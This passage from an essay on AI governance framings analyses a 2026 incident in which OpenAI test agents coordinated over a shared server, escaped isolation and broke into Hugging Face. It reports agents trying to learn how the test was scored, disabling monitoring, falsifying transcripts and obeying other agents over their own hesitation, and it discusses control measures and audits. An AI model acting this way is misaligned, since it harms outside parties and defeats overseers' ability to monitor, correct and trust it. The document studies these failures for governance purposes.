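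Onur Bakiner, a political scientist, studied lawmaking more directly. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that in a 2023 study he analysed 302 responses to the draft AI Act. Different groups described the problem differently, disagreeing about what AI is, how far law can or should steer technology, and how much lawmakers should intervene in scientific disputes. Many also disagreed with the lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect the rules.

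These responses show that people brought competing framings to an actual legislative process, which three manifestos cannot show. They do not show which framings influenced the final Act. To find out, a researcher would have to match particular changes between the draft and the final Act to particular responses. Even a match might reflect a company's lobbying budget rather than how it described AI.

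Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, make the bolder claim that the story of catastrophic AI is already "materializing in policy decisions". They cite Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also cite SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind that warning, helped to draft.

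The Californian case is more informative because the influence of people who fear extinction can be traced to the text of a bill. But the governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and the state later adopted SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Von der Leyen's speech is harder to interpret. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models, and the final Act does. Warnings about extinction spread widely in between, but so did ChatGPT, which gave lawmakers a reason to add such rules even if they never thought about extinction. The main evidence Bareis and colleagues collected is a review of 81 academic papers, which shows how scholars write about the risk but not why legislators vote as they do.

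### A new name for AI

In September 2026 the US government changed its vocabulary for AI by order. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) is an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29. It tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*

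The order therefore changed the name but not the framing. It gave no new answer to what the government should study, which quantity it should track, what would count as failure or who has to act. A program that sorts a department's mail is now officially "super intelligence", though it is nowhere near exceeding human performance in nearly all domains. Trump had made the same change of name in a speech to the United Nations a week earlier. He began with "Whoever wins AI" and corrected himself to "whoever wins ‘super intelligence’, wins", but he still described a race.

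A change of name can still cause confusion. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported on December 6 that some agencies were still writing "AI". The White House has launched a "super intelligence" competition for children, and the Sanders and Casar bill would imprison people for building superintelligence. If a pollster now asks whether the government should support "super intelligence", some people may answer with chatbots in mind and others with Good's ultraintelligent machine in mind.

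In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) objects to the terms "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". John McCarthy chose the first in 1955 for a funding proposal, largely to distinguish his project from cybernetics, a rival field. Sinha argues that it has led people to compare machines with human minds ever since, and that "super intelligence" continues the mistake. Sinha sees only statistical prediction in these systems, but words such as "hallucination" for a false statement, or "rogue" for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, suggest a mind. In Sinha's view, this language misdirects both public concern and law.

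The history is a fair reason to distrust the names, but the claim about their effects is stronger than the evidence supports. Hou and colleagues tested this kind of language and found little or no immediate effect on opinion. They allow that years of repetition might shift opinion more than one reading session did, and Sinha could reasonably appeal to that possibility. "Statistical prediction" describes how a model produces text, but the description would not have helped Hugging Face's engineers anticipate what the agents were about to do.

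The American renaming could still change how AI is framed. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Federal law now defines AI broadly enough to include a program that ranks job applicants. If Congress replaced that definition with one that covered only systems more capable than people, rules that rely on the definition would no longer apply to the hiring program, and officials would have to start measuring how machines compare with people.

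## How can institutions be designed when the right framing is uncertain?

Lawmakers have to write rules for AI before anyone has settled which framing is right. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why this is hard. Investigators agree on most of what OpenAI's agents did, but people with different framings blame different causes and want different remedies.

### One break-in, six explanations

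On July 8, OpenAI began testing how well several models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and told each one to break into a program and bring back a hidden code as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some of the tasks were impossible by accident. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Those that got stuck began leaving messages for one another on a shared server, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved 198. They also used the server to reach the internet, and by July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

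Two staff members of the evaluation nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents expected to find the test's answers at Hugging Face, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Many already had the right code but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. It had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

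Someone who uses the relative-intelligence framing will notice that the models found unknown flaws, combined them and kept going for days. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The obvious remedy is to hold back stronger models until developers can show that they can control them. OpenAI did some of this itself when it paused part of its latest models' training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

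California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects the story of a "rogue" AI. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, he argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. This is a weak excuse for OpenAI's conduct, though it does give fair reason to doubt that one lawsuit will solve the problem.

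Good evidence also supports the ordinary-technology explanation. An internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand the significance of these findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signals. OpenAI had also left its monitoring tools off during these tests. It later found that its current tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. At that rate, about seven agents might have attacked instead of 700. Even seven might have been too many, since a single agent set up the main message board.

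Someone who expects a society of machines would see the agents' cooperation as the main cause. They divided the work and adopted one another's goals. One agent paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but they had no authority over the rest. OpenAI is now isolating agents more strictly and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

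The remaining two framings concern the company's purpose and its incentives. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation is a defendant in California's suit. A believer in stewardship would ask why nobody with a duty to outsiders could stop the tests. An analyst of wealth and power would emphasise Bonta's allegation that OpenAI put growth before safety, and his objection that the public should not have to pay for protection against a company's experiments.

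| Framing | Main cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Relative intelligence | Models able to find and combine unknown flaws | Hold back stronger models until developers can control them |
| Responsibility | OpenAI's decision to run dangerous tests without proper oversight | Court orders, penalties and loss of profits |
| Stewardship | No guardian of outsiders' interests with power over the tests | A standing body that can halt them |
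| Services and society | Agents with separate tasks pooling their work | Isolation, and training to refuse unauthorised instructions |
| Ordinary technology | Impossible tasks, weak barriers and missed warnings | Repairs, monitoring and clear rules for raising an alarm |
| Wealth and power | A company that gains from speed while others bear the risk | Make it bear the cost, and give outsiders a say |

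These causes are compatible, and removing any one of several might have prevented the attack. The practical disagreement is about which cause will remain in future incidents. OpenAI can fix most of the problem with better engineering if monitoring continues to work on much more capable models, but otherwise only the first remedy may be enough.

### Tests for continuity or a break

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies or breaking with it. The last column applies them to late 2026.

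| Test | Sign of continuity | Sign of a break | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple trends predict what models can do | Predictions fail abruptly in many fields | Members of two opposing camps jointly expected progress in science to be much slower |
| Self-improvement | People oversee improvements to AI | AI materially improves itself without oversight | Agents finish many research tasks, but people still direct the work |
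| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight | Monitors can detect the July attack, but some agents have been able to disable monitoring |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data limit progress | Synthetic data and plentiful computing remove the limits | Computing is still expensive |
| Absorption | Jobs, schools and law adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months | A quarter of American businesses use AI |

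The governance test is the most relevant to the break-in, and its result is unclear. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, according to Bonta, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. He also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number means little without the number of test runs. Eighty failures would be a rate of one in 1,000 if there were 80,000 runs, but one in 100,000 if there were 8 million. Officials would also need to know how serious the failures were and whether the rate was rising.

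Makrehchi gives no numerical thresholds, so two people can read the same evidence differently. One could call the work of OpenAI's research agents a material improvement, and the other could object that people check that work. Officials could avoid some of this disagreement by choosing a threshold in advance. For example, they might agree that governance is failing if the rate of serious incidents doubles in a year when companies monitor every test. But even with an agreed threshold, the clearest evidence that harm is growing faster than oversight would arrive when oversight could no longer do much about it.

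The tests also leave out much of what separates the six framings. They can help someone choose between the relative intelligence and ordinary technology framings, but they don't measure how the gains from AI are distributed, so AI could pass every test of continuity while its owners took nearly all the gains.

Makrehchi proposes replacing the question "Which is it?" with "Where are we on both curves?" He would govern most uses of AI with standards, audits and liability, and reserve staged releases, shutdown mechanisms and international coordination for extreme cases. In support, he lists past upheavals, including the printing press, the Black Death and nuclear weapons, and argues that societies eventually absorbed them all. The list is less reassuring than he suggests, because it also includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops, people and diseases between continents after 1492,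 which the Aztec and Inca states did not survive.

### What evidence cannot settle

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly philosophical. They call the two sides transformationalists and sceptics, and trace their disagreement to three questions: whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and what course technology follows in the long run.

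Their history illustrates the third question. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction to propose a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. His coal figures could not show whether the growth would last. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has a similar weakness, because a sceptic can accept all his data and still doubt that a new technology will always replace one that has reached its limit.

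Fisher and Severini conclude that governments rely too much on technical experts. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the 2023 warning about extinction from AI by presenting it as the view of "scientists and experts", though experts were deeply divided. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the warning, has said that optimists and pessimists differ largely in temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed".

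Their argument works best for predictions several decades ahead. Over a few years, people can see whether forecasts succeed and learn from the results. No one at Hugging Face needed to decide whether a machine can truly be intelligent before repairing the damage. But Fisher and Severini also identify a danger in acting on the transformationalist view too soon. A government that expects the first country with advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to race, and its rivals may then race as well, in which case the government's framing would have helped produce the situation it feared.

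Many disputes between framings combine a factual question with a question of value.

| Question of fact | Related question of value |
|---|---|
| Will monitoring work on more capable models? | How large a risk of disaster is acceptable? |
| What did OpenAI know before July? | How much care should the public demand? |
| Would strict liability make companies more careful? | Should a company pay for harm it could not foresee? |
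| Will AI reduce workers' share of income? | How equal should incomes be? |
| Could an AI protect later generations better than a parliament can? | May it overrule people alive today? |

California's suit contains both kinds. According to the complaint, OpenAI has claimed that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In its August account, OpenAI says instead that an internal alert on July 19 led it to discover the break-in and notify Hugging Face. Emails and logs should settle which version is correct. A judge will still have to decide how much foresight the law should require, and so whether a company that sees one agent reach the internet in May ought to expect 700 of them to attack a third party in July.

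### Where the institutions conflict

A government could try to avoid choosing by adopting every framing's institutions at once, but some of them work against each other.

MIRI's halt would need an authority able to stop every dangerous project. People who worry about concentrated power would rather have many centres of control, because a single office could be captured or misled. The response to the break-in came from many centres. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California sued in November, though its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had earlier reached an agreement with OpenAI tied to its conversion into a for-profit company. It helps that other states can act if his office becomes reluctant to criticise the result of that agreement. But the states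 all acted after the break-in, and none could have halted a project in another country.

A second conflict is between secrecy and openness. Publishing details of an attack helps other companies defend themselves, but it can also teach attackers. Security engineers often tell the software's maker first and publish after the flaw is fixed. Trade secrets are harder to handle. OpenAI let METR quote only 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning and removed some figures. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting its methods, but a company can also claim that interest to hide an embarrassing mistake. Someone outside the company would have to judge which details need protection.

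Governments also have to choose between requiring a licence beforehand and imposing liability afterwards. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of leading models before release, 17 months after he had revoked President Biden's rules. Even a compulsory review before release would have missed the model mainly responsible for the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. A licence would also have to cover training and internal tests. Liability already covers those, as California's suit shows, but only after someone has suffered harm. Combining licences with liability creates another problem. If a licence protects a company from lawsuits, a careless company can escape liability because its inspector was careless too. Without that protection, companies have less reason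 to volunteer information to the inspector.

### A choice under uncertainty

Suppose a government thinks either the relative-intelligence framing or the ordinary-technology framing is right, and must choose one of three policies. The losses below are invented, and higher numbers are worse.

| Policy | Loss if relative intelligence is right | Loss if ordinary technology is right | Largest regret |
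|---|---|---|---|
| Central licensing | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Open diffusion | 80 | 10 | 60 |
| Audits with incident reporting | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the loss from the best policy under the same framing. If the relative intelligence framing is right, audits lead to a loss of 50 and licensing, the best policy, leads to a loss of 20, so the regret from choosing audits is 30. If the ordinary technology framing is right, the regret from choosing audits is 10. Audits have the smallest worst-case regret, which makes them attractive to a government that has no idea which framing is more likely.

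A government willing to estimate probabilities can compare expected losses. Let p be the probability that relative intelligence is right. The expected loss is 60 − 40p for licensing, 10 + 70p for open diffusion and 20 + 30p for audits. Diffusion has the lowest expected loss if p is under 25%, audits if p is between 25% and about 57%, and licensing if p is higher. Two officials who put p at 30% and 55% could disagree strongly about AI and still both choose audits.

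The table can also show the value of better evidence. With p at 40%, audits have an expected loss of 32. If the government could learn the right framing before choosing, it would pick licensing or diffusion accordingly, and its expected loss would fall to 14. Audits and incident reports can supply some of that evidence. They also leave the government free to move to licensing later, which is much harder after open diffusion.

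The comparison depends on the invented losses, however. Someone who expects superintelligence to cause extinction would consider 80 and 50 in the first column far too low. If those losses were 8,000 and 5,000, licensing would have the lowest expected loss once p passed 0.8%. The main argument would then be about how bad the outcome would be and whether a small chance of it should outweigh every other concern, rather than about how likely the framing is.

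The table cannot represent all six framings either. A prediction such as "AI will remain an ordinary technology" can have a probability because it may turn out to be true or false. But "Companies should answer for what they build" is a judgment about what ought to happen, so assigning it a probability of 40% would make little sense.

### Measures that several framings support

People can support the same institution for different reasons. Some might want outside auditors to find dangerous abilities, others to preserve evidence for a court or show the public what a powerful company is doing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, includes such auditors. Its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed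 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists some dates the companies have since agreed to. By December 31, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

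The auditors have no deadline. The companies will hire them a month before the standards are due and will write the standards themselves. An auditor can show that a company broke its own rules, but that helps little if the rules are weak. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to many risky securities while taking fees from the banks that issued them. An AI auditor who depends on the company for future work would face a similar temptation.

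Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than a visitor can. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

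METR's July investigation shows why longer access would help. Its team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the dates METR could study, leaving out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The team relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though it found the AI agents it used were often unreliable. OpenAI supplied more data when METR pointed out gaps, and METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

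METR also said that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Embedding evaluators permanently in a company does not remove that pressure, because the company can still end the arrangement. Unlike bank examiners, who are backed by a regulator's legal powers, these evaluators can't order anyone to stop a test. METR's work at both companies creates another risk, because problems its methods fail to detect at one may also go undetected at the other.

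Some readers wanted investigators to have much stronger powers. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* asked for the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, by law if necessary. METR itself wants independent investigations into why agents misbehave, whether particular training runs encouraged it, and whether the planned repairs would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and a company may have trained another model by then.

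Incident reporting would spread lessons between companies and supply the numbers needed for Makrehchi's governance test. In October, the leaders of Trump's AI task force warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of these leaders will build a system for early warnings of breaches and other failures, but that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

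The trigger for a reporting rule matters a great deal, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company. If companies had to report only confirmed attacks on outsiders, OpenAI's reporting period would have started after the damage. If they had to report any unauthorised internet access during a test, it could have started in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The second rule would produce many more false alarms to sort through.

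Records can also be misleading. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Investigators therefore need logs that the agents cannot access.

Reporting can also conflict with liability. Bonta cites OpenAI's own publications against it, so other companies' lawyers may advise them to publish less. American aviation reduces this conflict by protecting some reports. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty. Claimants cannot use the Safety Board's crash reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though they can use the underlying facts. Similar rules for AI could protect prompt, honest reports while leaving companies liable for the harm and for anything they concealed.

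### Can a compromise fail under every framing?

A policy halfway between two good policies may be worse than both. Audits, for example, might do nothing to stop a dangerous model, yet burden harmless ones and falsely reassure the public. They could also strengthen the largest companies, since a $2 million audit would hardly matter to OpenAI but could ruin a small competitor.

The decision table shows when this objection succeeds. Audits did well there partly because their loss under the relative-intelligence framing was 50. If that loss were above 68, no value of p would give audits the lowest expected loss, and if it were above 70, licensing would have the smallest worst-case regret too. A government that chooses audits is therefore relying on them to prevent a good deal of harm even if the machines become very capable.

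Lawmakers who are unsure which framing is right can improve their odds of regulating well by setting different rules for different systems rather than one moderate rule for all. A program that schedules hospital appointments doesn't need the same supervision as an unreleased model that can find unknown security flaws. Lawmakers could leave the scheduling program to existing regulators and require audits only for developers of models like the second. This would spare most small companies from audits, but officials would need a reliable way to tell which models are dangerous.

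Audits would also prevent more harm if certain findings automatically led to a halt. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A law could turn this into an outside check, for example by requiring a company to stop testing a highly capable model whenever monitoring failed and to get a regulator's permission before restarting. The company would have to accept these conditions before the test, when it did not yet know which result it would want to explain away. The Accord gives its auditors no such power, so an auditor who found a dangerous test running without monitors could report it but not make the company stop.
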